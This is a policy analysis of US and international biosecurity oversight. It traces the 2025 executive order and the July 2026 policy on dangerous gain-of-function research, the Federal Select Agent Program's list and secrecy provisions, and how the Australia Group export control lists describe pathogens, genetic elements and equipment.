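In May 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). Section 4(a) instructs the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy to "revise or replace" the 2024 policy within 120 days. Some accounts state that Trump rescinded the policy, but no section of the order does so.

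The president signed the order on 5 May 2025, one day before the 2024 policy was to take effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) reports that on 7 May, NIH withdrew NOT-OD-25-061, its notice on how it would apply that policy. A reader who saw that NIH had rescinded the notice could easily have mistaken it for the policy itself. Months later, *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from ASPR, the preparedness office within HHS, still stated that agencies "will revise or replace" the 2024 policy.

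The 2024 policy legally remained in force until the government replaced it in July 2026, but NIH, the largest funder of biomedical research, had withdrawn its instructions for applying the policy the day after it took effect. The order also called for a suspension of federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime, and NIH stopped accepting applications for such research.

The order dropped the agent list. Its definition of dangerous gain-of-function research covers any infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease, and it lists seven outcomes that closely follow the 2012 categories. The later policy corrected a flaw in this definition. The definition's first sentence describes research that makes an agent more able to cause disease or more transmissible, but some of the seven outcomes do neither. For example, an agent that escapes detection need not be more infectious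 than before.

### The 2026 policy covers any biological agent

The new policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the order's deadline. The government released it on 28 July, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), published by FASEB, a federation of biological research societies. The new policy replaces the 2024 policy and the oversight the government set up in 2012, 2014 and 2017.

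Dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, as the US Government now defines it, has three elements:

1. **A biological agent.** This means any microorganism, infectious material or biologically derived toxin that can harm a living thing, spoil food, water, equipment or other materials, or damage natural resources.
2. **One of seven outcomes.** The research seeks the outcome, achieves it or has a substantial risk of achieving it.
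3. **Serious consequences.** The research could result in "significant negative societal consequences", such as the uncontrolled spread of a disease that overwhelms hospitals, or trade losses from an outbreak that affects an important farm product.

The government will not fund research that has all three elements. A second class, *potential* DGOF research, covers work that "could potentially" produce one of the outcomes and have such consequences. An agency may fund this work only after a new independent body has reviewed the proposal and made a recommendation. The project must also include changes or safeguards to keep it from becoming DGOF research.

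The first element excludes very little. Read literally, "biological agent" includes even the baker's yeast in Casadevall's example. The seven outcomes exclude more, but they set no minimum size of change. The third element therefore has to do most of the filtering that the agent list used to do. The 2026 policy needs a threshold because it withholds money, whereas the Fink committee's classes could do without one.

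The policy now covers both invented projects. The government will not fund the animal virus experiment if it seeks to create a strain that could start a serious epidemic, whether or not the virus is on a list. The antibiotic project has to pass the same test. If older drugs would still control the resistant bacterium, the consequences are probably too small for the prohibition to apply. Otherwise, the team could lose its funding for an experiment that would have needed a plan in 2014. A footnote to the definition requires reviewers to weigh any contribution to new medicines and vaccines against the possible harm.

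Under a second footnote, the outcome on harmful consequences includes the creation of mirror organisms, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary organisms use. Nobody has made one, so a list of pathogens that laboratories hold would be unlikely to include them. The footnote also fills a gap in the categories. The NSABB's 2006 draft covered research that would "generate a novel agent", but the government left out those words in 2012 and did not restore them in 2026. Without the footnote, a reviewer would have to decide whether making a new organism counts as "enhancing" the harm done by an existing one.

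The policy has no agent list, but it still names one type of agent, mirror organisms. The attention hazard is small because scientists had already warned about them in the journal *Science*. The footnote gives no hint of how to make them.

The third element covers knowledge as well as microbes, because its consequences include information hazards. An experiment might lose its funding because of what people could learn from its results, even if the altered microbe never left the laboratory. The older definition of DURC already covered knowledge that others could misuse. Under the earlier policies, an agency could fund such work after approving a plan to reduce the risks, but now it may not fund any work that meets the DGOF definition. However, the 2026 policy does not define an information hazard or explain how serious one must be. Researchers must consider "informational" and "epistemic"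 risks when they assess a proposal, but the policy gives no example of either.

The prohibition does not cover purely computational research unless the research involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has designated as a concern. The government must maintain a list of these, even though the policy no longer lists agents.

### How the outcome categories changed from 2004 to 2026

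These rules at first specified no particular agents, then covered 15, then about 91, and then all agents. The outcomes they covered changed much less. The table's third column represents both the 2012 and 2014 policies, which had the same scope.

| Property | 2004: Fink report | 2012 and 2014 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done by the agent | Virulence | Widened to "harmful consequences" | Split into virulence and toxicity, including new toxins | Rejoined; mirror organisms added in a footnote |
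| Immunity and vaccines | Making a vaccine ineffective | Widened to all immunity; justified work exempt | Kept for existing immunity; exemption dropped | Kept for "beneficial" immune responses and immunisation |
| Resistance to treatment | Antibiotics and antivirals | Widened to other treatments and prevention; merged with detection | Split off | Merged with detection again |
| Escape from detection | A class of its own | Merged with resistance | Split off | Merged with resistance again |
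| Transmissibility | A class of its own | Merged with stability and dissemination | Split off | Merged again |
| Stability and dissemination | Mostly within weaponisation | Named; merged with transmissibility | Split off | Merged again |
| Host range | A class of its own | Kept; tropism added | Kept | Kept |
| Susceptibility of the host | Absent | Added | Kept | Kept; human, animal and plant hosts named |
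| Re-creation of extinct agents | No class of its own | Added, for listed agents only | Moved to Category 2 | Restored, for any agent |
| Use as a weapon | A class of its own | Dropped | Absent | Absent |

The nine outcomes in the 2024 policy mostly cover the same research as the earlier seven, but in narrower categories. The policy split three of the older categories into two each and moved the one on extinct agents to Category 2. In 2026 the government reversed all four changes and returned almost to the 2012 wording.

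Some smaller differences could decide a case. The 2012 exemption for clinically or agriculturally justified work on immunity is gone. It was less necessary in the 2024 version, because the outcome covered only changes to a pathogen or toxin, and research on suppressing a transplant patient's immune system would not normally involve either. The 2026 version instead uses the word "beneficial", which presumably leaves room for treatments that suppress a harmful immune response. The sixth outcome covers human, animal and plant hosts, although the executive order mentioned only humans. Cobb's summary gives the order's narrower version, so a reader relying on it might overlook research on crops and livestock.

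Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, also observes that most of the seven outcomes go back to the Fink report. He is a virologist who has long criticised risky experiments, and he welcomes the policy. These categories have survived revisions under four administrations, which is some evidence that they are workable, but they may also have survived because policymakers tend to copy earlier texts. None of the policies includes a study of how well the categories had identified dangerous work.

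### Why the list went, and what replaced it

The 2026 policy states "a shift from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach" in a single sentence and gives no argument for it. The executive order had required a clear definition of the research it covered, but it did not criticise the agent list. *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the White House fact sheet on the order, cites weak enforcement, a lack of transparency and too little top-down oversight as problems, any of which the government could have fixed while keeping the list.

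The best available explanation for dropping the agent list therefore comes from the NSABB's working groups in 2023. A list can only contain agents that somebody has already thought to include, while the concern is about what an experiment might create. Wain-Hobson praises the review of borderline projects for a similar reason, since no number of lists could cover everything that research may produce. Officials may well have had such arguments in mind, but the published documents do not confirm it.

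None of these documents gives secrecy as a reason. Removing the list made the policy less specific, because the policy no longer connects named agents with dangerous outcomes. But anyone can still read the older policies, and the select agent list remains public and in force. The change is not evidence that officials thought publishing the 15 names had been unsafe.

The label "risk-based" also somewhat overstates how much the new policy differs from earlier ones. The policies of 2012, 2014 and 2024 all required a judgement about the risk of misuse once a project fell inside the grid. The new policy removes the grid, which served as a mechanical first filter, and relies on judgement from the start.

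Dropping the list gave institutions more work. Under the 2014 policy, a laboratory with none of the 15 agents had nothing to assess. Now every institution that receives federal money for life sciences research must check all of its life sciences projects against the definitions. Each lead researcher who applies for federal funds must attest in writing whether the proposed work is DGOF or potential DGOF research, and the new review body may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year. If a project unexpectedly turns out to meet the DGOF definition, the researcher must stop it immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules may lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

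The penalties make an unclear boundary worse for both sides. A researcher who is unsure about an experiment has good reason to abandon it, even if it is harmless. The policy explains "potential" by reusing the 2024 test of a non-trivial likelihood, but it does not define the "substantial risk" that separates prohibited research from research that may go to review. *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a working paper from the policy research organisation RAND, urges agencies to adopt objective and transparent criteria for DGOF research.

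An agent list could have served as one such criterion without limiting the policy's scope. Officials could have made review automatic for listed agents and let reviewers judge the rest, much as the 2024 policy combined a list with the open definition of a PEPP. That would have kept an easy test for familiar cases, but it might also have encouraged reviewers to treat anything off the list as safe, the habit that critics of the old system wanted to end.

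### The review body and the missing guidance

Much now depends on guidance that agencies have yet to issue. They had until 18 October 2026 to set up the independent review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions. Departments have until 16 January 2027 to issue guidance specific to their own missions. These deadlines count from the date on the policy, and each would be eight days later if counted from its release on 28 July.

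There is no known announcement of either the review body or the guidance. The law firm Jones Day (2026) summarised the policy in a newsletter dated 17 November without mentioning that either had appeared. A short summary might well leave that out, so the agencies may still have met their deadlines. NIH published a draft biosafety policy in August, open for comment until 19 October, but it covers laboratory safety in general and is meant to replace the old NIH guidelines on genetic engineering.

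The delay matters to laboratories because their suspended projects cannot restart until the guidance is out and the review body exists. The NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) told researchers that projects the agency had paused as potentially dangerous would stay paused until its own requirements were in place.

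## How does the select agent list name threats, and what does it keep secret?

The July 2026 research policy dropped its own list of agents but left the select agent list in force, stating that it does not modify the authority of the Federal Select Agent Program, which administers that list. Research policy mainly determines which experiments the government will fund, while the select agent rules determine who may possess, use or transfer certain organisms and toxins. Those rules apply to private companies with no federal grants as well as to universities.

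### Three statutes and three regulations

The Federal Select Agent Program starts its own history in 1995, with the arrest of a microbiologist who had misrepresented himself to obtain a dangerous bacterium by mail. The conviction was for mail and wire fraud, since federal law did not yet require a licence to own the bacterium. Congress closed the gap in stages:

1. The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 told HHS to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. A laboratory that already held a listed agent and never shipped it had no duty to register.
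2. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made it a crime for "restricted persons", such as fugitives and people convicted of serious crimes, to possess or ship a listed agent.
3. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 extended the rules to possession and use. In the same Act, U.S. Congress (2002) had the Department of Agriculture (USDA) regulate threats to animals and plants.

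Three regulations put the 2002 Act into effect. In the Code of Federal Regulations, 42 CFR Part 73 covers threats to people, 9 CFR Part 121 covers threats to animals, and 7 CFR Part 331 covers threats to plants. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of HHS, administers the first, and USDA administers the other two. Both departments regulate "overlap" agents, which threaten both people and animals.

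*Select Agents and Toxins*, the HHS regulation in the eCFR, forbids anyone to hold a listed agent without a certificate of registration, apart from some exemptions. A certificate lasts up to three years and covers particular agents and activities at one site. Everyone must pass a security check by the Attorney General before getting access to the agents. The laboratory must also keep an inventory, get approval before most transfers and report any theft or loss immediately. A hospital laboratory that finds a listed agent in a patient's sample does not have to register if it reports the finding and soon destroys the sample or transfers it to a registered laboratory.

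### How an agent gets onto the list

HHS must list each agent and toxin that has "the potential to pose a severe threat to public health and safety", according to the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*. It has to consider:

- the effect of exposure on human health;
- how contagious the agent is and how it reaches people;
- whether drugs and vaccines are available and effective;
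- any other criteria it thinks appropriate, including the needs of children and other vulnerable groups.

HHS has used the last item to add its own factors. Its 2024 rule in the Federal Register mentions the ability to alter an agent genetically and the burden on the health care system.

USDA uses similar criteria, but the U.S. Code's *Regulation of certain biological agents and toxins* also requires it to consider whether listing an agent would seriously harm research on the disease, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the agent off. The statute for HHS has no such test, although listing also hinders research in human medicine. Registering for the first time is expensive for a vaccine laboratory. CDC has estimated first-year costs of about $79,000 for a medium-sized research laboratory, with a range from $41,000 to $937,000.

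Neither statute gives the criteria weights or defines "severe", so officials and the experts they consult must judge which agents to list. The criteria cover the agent and the available defences, but not whether anyone wants to use the agent or would succeed. A listing is therefore evidence that a department thinks the agent could do severe harm, but it gives little information about the probability of an attack.

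### The two-yearly review

Both departments must review and republish their lists every two years, or more often if needed. Under the 1996 Act there was no specific guidance on updating, according to *ACE LabSecurity Analysis Act*, an analysis of the 2002 legislation.

The Federal Select Agent Program currently lists 63 agents and toxins, down from 67 in December 2020. CDC added one in 2021, and HHS and USDA removed five in rules that took effect on 16 January 2025, according to the program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*. HHS alone regulates 36 of the entries on the program's *Select Agents and Toxins List*. Another 8 are overlap agents, 13 are threats to animals and 6 are threats to plants.

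Reviews can take far longer than two years. CDC's docket for the latest changes has a 2020 number, but CDC (2024) did not publish its proposal until January 2024, and the final rule followed that December. USDA wrote in its companion rule (Federal Register, 2024) that it started its review within two years of completing the previous one. If that meets the legal requirement, the law sets a deadline only for starting a review. Even after CDC's long review, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) left some of the proposed regulatory changes for a separate action. As of 18 August 2026, the HHS lists had not changed again.

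Listing a new pathogen can take even longer. The virus that caused the SARS epidemic of 2003 did not become a select agent until October 2012. Akst reported in *Cranking Up Biosecurity* that CDC added it together with two recently discovered haemorrhagic fever viruses, and that there was concern the change could hamper research.

### Tier 1

For years the rules had no separate tier for the most worrying agents. In July 2010, President Obama found in Executive Order 13546 that the lack of clearly defined, risk-based security measures had raised concern, and that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage legitimate research. He ordered the departments to designate as Tier 1 the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most significant potential for mass casualties or for devastating effects on the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. He also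 told them to consider shortening the whole list.

Fifteen of the 63 entries are now in Tier 1. The latest revision moved one virus up to Tier 1, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *2025 SA Grams* (2025). A laboratory with a Tier 1 agent must assess whether each person is suitable before giving them access, keep monitoring them afterwards, and hold yearly briefings on insider threats. It also needs at least three physical security barriers and an intrusion alarm.

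Many of the 63 names on the list are in any microbiology textbook. The Tier 1 marks reveal more, because they show which agents officials most fear someone will misuse. This is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, because it narrows an attacker's search. But a secret tier would not have worked, because hundreds of people in registered laboratories have to know whether the stricter rules apply to them.

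### How the entries are worded

Most entries are simply the name of a species or virus. Where a plain name would cover too much or too little, the departments have used other kinds of description:

- **What the organism makes.** One entry covers any species in a certain genus of bacteria that produces botulinum toxin.
- **Where it came from.** Another covers forms of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus that scientists have reconstructed and that can replicate.
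- **A test result.** For one poultry virus, only virulent strains count, and a footnote defines virulence partly by the score on a standard laboratory test.
- **A chemical pattern.** One family of toxins is so varied that the entry gives a general formula for the members it covers.
- **An exception.** Some names come with a footnote that excludes milder strains, but the laboratory must be able to show that it has one of those.

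Other clauses in the regulation cover altered material, so users can't escape the rules by making a small change to a listed organism. The rules apply to listed agents that someone has genetically modified, and to genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. HHS can exempt a weakened strain on request, but the rules apply again if a laboratory later restores or increases the strain's virulence.

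The regulation also defines a few categories by outcome. Nobody may deliberately make a select agent resistant to a drug without prior approval if the agent is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the resistance could compromise control of the disease. The 2012 grid has a column for the same outcome but covers fewer agents. An individual who breaks this rule can be fined up to $250,000, and an institution up to $500,000.

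### An engineered class without a recipe

The SARS virus has been a select agent since 2012, but SARS-CoV-2, the related virus that causes COVID-19, is not. In November 2021, CDC added an entry for chimeras, or hybrids, of the two viruses. It covers viruses "resulting from any deliberate manipulation" of SARS-CoV-2 to include genetic material that codes for the SARS virus's virulence factors.

The gap came from the way the rules treat names. If a laboratory modified the SARS virus, the result was already a select agent, because the rules cover modified forms of anything on the list. But the rules did not apply if the laboratory added part of the SARS virus to the unlisted virus, since a single gene cannot produce an infectious virus. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2021) describes the concern that a chimera of the two might combine the transmissibility of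 one parent with the severity of the other. CDC admitted that it could not predict how infectious or virulent such chimeras would be, and listed them because of the threat they might pose.

The wording identifies the two parent agents, the general function of the material transferred between them and that the transfer is deliberate. It leaves out which virulence factors matter and how anyone would transfer them. Because "any deliberate manipulation" covers every technique, leaving out the technique also makes the rule broader. On the six-step scale, the entry links named agents to an outcome. It is more specific than any of the Fink report's classes but doesn't describe a method.

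CDC had to supply some of the missing detail after two of the three comments it received asked for clearer definitions of "virulence factor" and "chimera". The final rule, in the Federal Register (2023), defines virulence factors by their function, as genes or gene modifications associated with virulence that affect, for example, how a pathogen replicates and spreads. CDC put examples in separate guidance, much as the Fink committee had planned to pair short classes with longer guidelines. The third commenter thought existing guidance was enough and warned that the new entry could slow research and leave the country less prepared. CDC replied that guidance does not have the force of law.

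The public consultation was potentially more hazardous than the list entry. CDC invited the public to comment on any virulence factors from the SARS virus that would make SARS-CoV-2 more virulent, and said it would post the comments online unchanged. None of the three comments answered that question, according to CDC's summary. But an agency that avoids publishing instructions for making a virus more dangerous should also avoid asking the public to submit parts of them for posting online.

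By 7 September 2022, no laboratory had applied to work with the chimeras. CDC's figures don't show whether the new rule put laboratories off or none had wanted to do the work anyway.

### What the public may know, and what the law protects

The names, criteria and duties are all public, because laboratories must know them to comply. But the 2002 Act bars federal agencies from releasing facts about particular laboratories under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets members of the public request government records.

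| Subject | Public, or open to request under the ordinary rules | Protected from release |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | The names on the list | Which laboratory holds which agent |
| Laboratories | How many have registered, and of what kinds | Who and where they are |
| Security | The general requirements | The measures at a particular site or for a particular shipment |
| Thefts, losses and releases | Summaries and statistics | Each notification |
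| Inspections | Summaries and statistics | Details that identify a laboratory or its agents, if the agency finds that releasing them would endanger the public |

This division follows from who needs each piece of information. Thousands of scientists, suppliers and safety officers need to know that an agent is on the list. Hardly anyone outside the program needs to know which building holds it, and that information would help a thief. Naming a well-known pathogen adds little to what an attacker can already find out, but its location could be the hardest detail to discover. The Act therefore withholds information that would help someone obtain a specimen, and leaves the description of the threat open to debate.

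The Act also protects the program's national database and "any other compilation" that would disclose information about particular sites. Some of the individual facts are easy to find, since scientists who publish a paper on a select agent normally name their institution, and the secrecy clause applies to federal agencies, not to authors. Compiling those facts would still save an adversary a great deal of work. Congress backdated the clause to 1996 so that it would also cover records from the earlier program. Agencies have used it to refuse requests. ProPublica's *42 USC 262a(h)(1)(C)* counts 20 claims by HHS and 5 by the Department of Defense under the part that protects site security, in figures that seem to date from around 2008 and 2009.

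Secrecy makes the program harder to hold to account. People who live near a laboratory cannot use a records request to obtain its report of a theft or an accidental release. But if a release outside containment threatens public health, HHS must notify state and local authorities and, where necessary, the public. The Act also gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress. Since 2022, HHS has had to tell two congressional committees about any theft, loss or release at a federal laboratory within 72 hours of receiving the report.

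The Federal Select Agent Program also publishes an annual report. For 2024, when 230 institutions and companies had registered, it found that laboratories were compliant overall and that none of the few incidents had posed a significant risk to public health or agriculture. Outsiders cannot check this finding for individual laboratories, so they have to trust the inspectors.

### What a list of names misses

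Two reports from the US National Academies examined the weaknesses of listing threats by name. In *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences* (2006), a committee of the Institute of Medicine and the National Research Council argued that any list of specific agents has inherent limits. It recommended that officials consider the properties that make pathogens and toxins dangerous, and how new technology could change those properties. The chimeras illustrate the limits of a list, because the select agent rules did not cover them until November 2021.

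The committee's advice on assessing threats is harder to apply to licensing. Researchers cannot be sure what an experiment will produce, so if a rule required a licence for any "sufficiently dangerous" organism, they would have to guess whether they were breaking the law.

One alternative was to regulate by genetic sequence. If scientists could tell from an organism's DNA whether it was dangerous, the law could cover new and altered organisms without naming them. *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (National Research Council, 2010) concluded that nobody could predict pathogenicity or transmissibility from a sequence with the certainty a regulation needs, and that this would remain so for the foreseeable future. These properties depend on many genes acting together, and on the host and the environment. That forecast predates today's AI models for biology, so it is weak evidence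 about what is possible in 2026.

The 2010 committee thought a more modest system was feasible. Officials could use sequences to decide whether a piece of DNA belongs to an agent already on the list, which would define more precisely what each name covers. This would help with modified organisms and synthetic DNA, where it can be hard to say how much of a virus must be present for it to count as that virus. Companies that make DNA to order face this problem whenever they screen a customer's request. But the system would not identify new threats, because it would still start from the names on the list.

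The main argument for names is that they are clear enough to enforce. An inspector can open a freezer, compare its contents with the inventory and the certificate, and find a violation without judging anyone's intentions or predicting the result of an experiment. The laboratory can make the same comparison beforehand, which is only fair when a mistake can bring a fine or a prosecution. But scientists reclassify organisms, so the departments have to update the entries, and a laboratory may need a test to show that its strain is one of the exceptions. Still, both sides can usually check the answers to questions about classification and strains, which is often not true of the predictions that outcome categories require.

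## How do the Australia Group lists describe materials and equipment?

The Australia Group lists concern what a company or university may export, while the select agent rules govern what a laboratory in the United States may possess. The Australia Group lists cover equipment as well as organisms. An exporter, licensing official or customs officer has to decide whether a shipment matches an entry, often without ever speaking to the recipient.

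In early 1984, United Nations investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran and had bought at least some of the ingredients through legitimate trade, according to the Australia Group's *History*. Several countries responded with export controls on certain chemicals, but the controls differed from country to country and buyers tried to get around them. Australia proposed a meeting to make the controls consistent, and 15 countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985. The group added controls on biological agents in the early 1990s, after evidence that dual-use materials had gone to biological weapons programmes.

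### Consensus without legal force

The group now has 42 countries and the European Union (EU) as members. The newest member, India, joined in 2018, according to the Australia Group (2025) statement on its fortieth anniversary. An applicant must belong to the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, make, export or tranship items on the lists, and already have working export controls. Neither Russia nor China is a member. Australia permanently chairs the group and runs its small secretariat.

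According to *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025), the group makes every decision by consensus, so any member can block a change. Licensing and policy officials agree on most changes to the lists at their own meeting, usually without needing approval from the annual plenary. Between meetings, the group sometimes adopts a change by a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes if nobody objects before a deadline. Critics blame the consensus rule and the small number of meetings for slow responses to new technology, but Brockmann finds that the Australia Group has agreed on changes more consistently than similar groups for missiles, nuclear technology and conventional arms.

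None of these decisions is binding in law. The Australia Group's *Background Paper*, written when the group had about 30 members, calls it an informal arrangement whose participants "do not undertake any legally binding obligations". Exporters can still ship listed items, but they need a licence, which a government should refuse if it judges that the buyer wants the item for a weapons programme or that someone is likely to divert it. The group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) leave that judgement to each government alone.

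A "no undercut" policy discourages buyers from shopping around. If one member has refused to license an export, another must consult that member before licensing an essentially identical export to the same buyer.

### How the lists became public

Australia Group members shared some of their early lists with their chemical companies rather than the public, and asked the companies to report suspicious orders. An account published by the National Academies describes one such list, an informal "warning list" of chemicals and related equipment. The group issued its first joint paper about its activities on 10 December 1992.

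The biological lists seem to have been public almost from the start. IDSA (2008), an Indian defence research institute, dates the publication of the first one to 1992, and the Australia Group's online archive of publications goes back to 1993. The lists were probably hard to find at first, since the group was still only considering a website in 1999. By April 2005, the Australia Group (2005) was including its control lists in an anniversary booklet. It is unclear exactly when all the lists became public.

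The group's current reasons for publishing the lists are easier to establish than its original ones. In its latest plenary statement, the Australia Group (2026) notes that many countries outside the group use the lists in their own export controls, and argues that publishing them openly strengthens the norm against these weapons. According to Brockmann, the group has also tried to correct its image as a secret and exclusive cartel. As with the select agent list, there is also a practical reason, since companies have to know which of their products need a licence.

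The discussions behind the lists remain confidential, as do the risk assessments and the details of refused licences. The Australia Group does publish the factors it considers before it adds, changes or removes an item:

- whether anyone has used, made or sought the item for chemical or biological weapons;
- whether it has significant potential for such use;
- whether controlling it would hinder the spread or use of these weapons;
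- whether governments could implement and enforce the control at a reasonable cost.

The last two factors concern the control rather than the danger. An item that worries every member could therefore stay off the list because requiring a licence would achieve nothing, so an item's absence is weak evidence that it is harmless. A listing is better evidence of concern, but outsiders usually cannot check the intelligence behind it.

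### Pathogens and toxins

Two of the Australia Group's five lists cover chemical weapons, and the other three cover human and animal pathogens and toxins, plant pathogens, and dual-use biological equipment. Its *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026), dated 27 March, has 103 entries: 57 viruses, 22 bacteria, 2 fungi and 22 toxins. The 1992 list had 61, by IDSA's count. Part of the growth may come from reorganisation, since IDSA still described animal pathogens as a separate category in 2008. The March revision removed one virus and left its number blank.

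The list also defines the form a material must take to be controlled, because a name alone would not tell a customs officer what to do with a blood sample, a vaccine or a sick cow. The controls apply to isolated live cultures, including dormant or dried ones, to isolated or extracted toxins, and to deliberately contaminated material. They do not apply to a cow that caught a listed disease naturally, or to a licensed vaccine. The same rules apply whether the pathogen came from nature, was modified in a laboratory or was synthesised from scratch.

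Other notes protect ordinary trade. One entry covers only the strains of a bacterium that produce a particular toxin, so food-testing laboratories can still exchange the other strains for quality control. Another note exempts two kinds of toxin in packaged medicines that a government has approved.

The document ends with a warning list of seven organisms. A footnote describes one of them as "ubiquitous" but notes that past weapons programmes have acquired it. Requiring a licence for something that grows almost everywhere would be hard to justify under the fourth factor, but a warning can still encourage exporters to be careful.

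### Genetic elements

Someone could avoid a list of organisms by shipping only their genes. The Australia Group therefore also controls genetic elements, a term that includes whole genomes and smaller pieces of genetic material, and genetically modified organisms that contain the genes in question. The rule differs according to where a gene comes from:

| Source of the gene | When the control applies |
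|---|---|
| A listed virus | Whenever the gene is specific to that virus |
| A listed bacterium or fungus | When the gene is specific to that organism and either is a significant hazard to health or could "endow or enhance pathogenicity" |
| Any organism | When the gene codes for a listed toxin or part of one |

Only the middle row depends on a judgement about harm. The list gives no reason for the simpler rule for viruses, but bacteria and fungi have far more genes than most viruses, and many of those genes have nothing to do with disease. Controlling all of their genes would cover a lot of harmless research material.

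A technical note defines the quoted phrase, which applies if inserting the genetic material is likely to make the recipient organism more usable for deliberately causing disease or death. The note's examples of properties that might change include virulence, transmissibility, stability, host range, resistance to medical countermeasures and detectability. Most of these also appear in the Fink report's classes or the later US policies, so the Australia Group has in effect put a set of outcome categories inside an agent list.

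The outcome categories keep the control from covering every gene in a listed bacterium, and the agent list keeps it from covering every gene that might make some microbe more harmful. But the control also leaves out dangerous genes from unlisted organisms, unless they code for a listed toxin.

A university that wants to send a colleague abroad one gene from a listed bacterium probably needs a licence if the gene helps the bacterium survive an immune response, but probably not if it only helps the bacterium digest sugar. Nobody could tell samples of the two genes apart by looking at them, so customs officers have to rely on the sender's description. The sender may not know what the gene does, because scientists do not understand the function of every gene.

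The plant list has a similar control. The group clarified the wording in both lists in March 2022, and the US Commerce Department adopted the change the following January in the Federal Register (2023).

### Why equipment needs thresholds

A person reviewing a research proposal can ask the scientist what the project is for, but a customs officer has only a machine, an invoice and perhaps a manufacturer's data sheet. Breweries, vaccine factories and teaching laboratories all use fermenters, vessels for growing microbes under controlled conditions. If the equipment list covered all fermenters, a brewery supplier might need a licence for every foreign sale, and officials would have less time for the few orders that deserve attention. If it covered "fermenters suitable for making weapons", each exporter would have to guess what that meant, and officials in different countries might reach opposite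 conclusions about the same machine.

The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) avoids both problems by giving technical thresholds, which are measurable features that equipment must have, or values it must reach, before the control applies. The thresholds exclude equipment too limited to be of much concern and let manufacturers classify their products before anyone orders them. An official can compare a product's data sheet with the list entry without knowing much biology. To help officials apply the lists, the group publishes handbooks, which the US government updates.

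Research policies can work without such numbers. An experiment has no data sheet, and a committee of experts can spend weeks discussing a phrase such as "reasonably anticipated".

Some equipment entries use other kinds of description. The entry on high-containment laboratories refers to criteria in the third edition of a World Health Organization safety manual, from 2004. Citing a particular edition keeps the entry's meaning fixed when the organisation revises its advice. An exclusion for medical isolators is based on purpose and applies to those "specially designed" for nursing or transporting infected patients. In 2021 the group added software for machines that make genetic material, which it describes by function, without a number. According to the US rule quoted in Visual Compliance's *Commerce control list expansion of controls on certain biological equipment software* (2021), the entry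 covers software "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data".

The equipment list is still the most specific of the four precedents. The Fink report describes the result of an experiment and the select agent list mostly names organisms, but an equipment entry may describe a manufactured object closely enough for someone to identify it in a catalogue. Such an entry does not fit neatly on the six-step scale, because it need not mention any agent or outcome, and it contains no instructions for using the equipment to do harm. But it does reveal the level of performance at which governments start to worry, so a buyer can order something just below that threshold.

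Thresholds also become outdated as equipment changes, and they are hard to set for a technology that is still developing. Brockmann points out that the technical features that might define an entry may be changing quickly, and that governments hesitate to burden a young industry or lack a shared view of the risk. The group set up an advisory body on synthetic biology in 2008, well before it added the software entry.

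The Australia Group's 2026 statement, issued after its June plenary in Paris, mentions artificial intelligence in one sentence, which says that participants discussed emerging technology "including artificial intelligence and noted both its benefits and risks". The statement announces no control on AI models, though it reports unspecified updates to the lists "in response to the changing threat landscape".

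### How members turn the lists into law

Exporters have no legal duty to follow the lists until a government writes them into its own law. In the United States, the Commerce Department does this by amending the Export Administration Regulations, which contain the Commerce Control List. A rule published on 23 December 2024 put into effect the decisions of four Australia Group meetings (Federal Register, 2024). The earliest meeting was in Rome in February 2023, so some changes may have waited almost two years. The software entry took about five months. When one member adopts a change before another, the same product can need a licence in one country and not in the other.

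The EU combines the Australia Group's entries with those of the other export control groups in a single dual-use list. Its dual-use regulation applies directly in every member state, but national authorities issue the licences. The United Kingdom has kept a similar combined list since leaving the EU. The *UK export control list* (2025) marks entries that come from the Australia Group with the letter A, so exporters can trace a legal duty to its source.

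Many countries outside the Australia Group also use its lists. A 2004 UN Security Council resolution required all states to have effective export controls, and many have since introduced them. Brockmann reports that most of these states use some version of the group's lists, often by copying the EU's. Three non-members have formally declared that they follow the group's guidelines: Kazakhstan in 2015, and Albania and Montenegro in 2025.

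It is harder to know whether the controls work. In its *Background Paper*, the group accepted that nobody could establish their effectiveness "in an absolute manner", but claimed that the controls had clearly raised the cost of acquiring chemical weapons. For biological weapons, it only hoped for similar results. This assessment is the group's own and is more than two decades old.

### Catch-all controls for unlisted goods

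In June 2002 the group announced *New measures to fight the spread of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, which for the first time explicitly aimed to keep these items from terrorist groups. The group also adopted catch-all controls, which can require a licence for goods that are not on any list.

Under the guidelines' catch-all controls, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities tell it that the item may be intended for chemical or biological weapons. If the exporter itself knows of such a purpose, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. A government with intelligence about a buyer can therefore stop a shipment of equipment that falls just below a threshold, or of a device that did not exist when the group last revised its lists.

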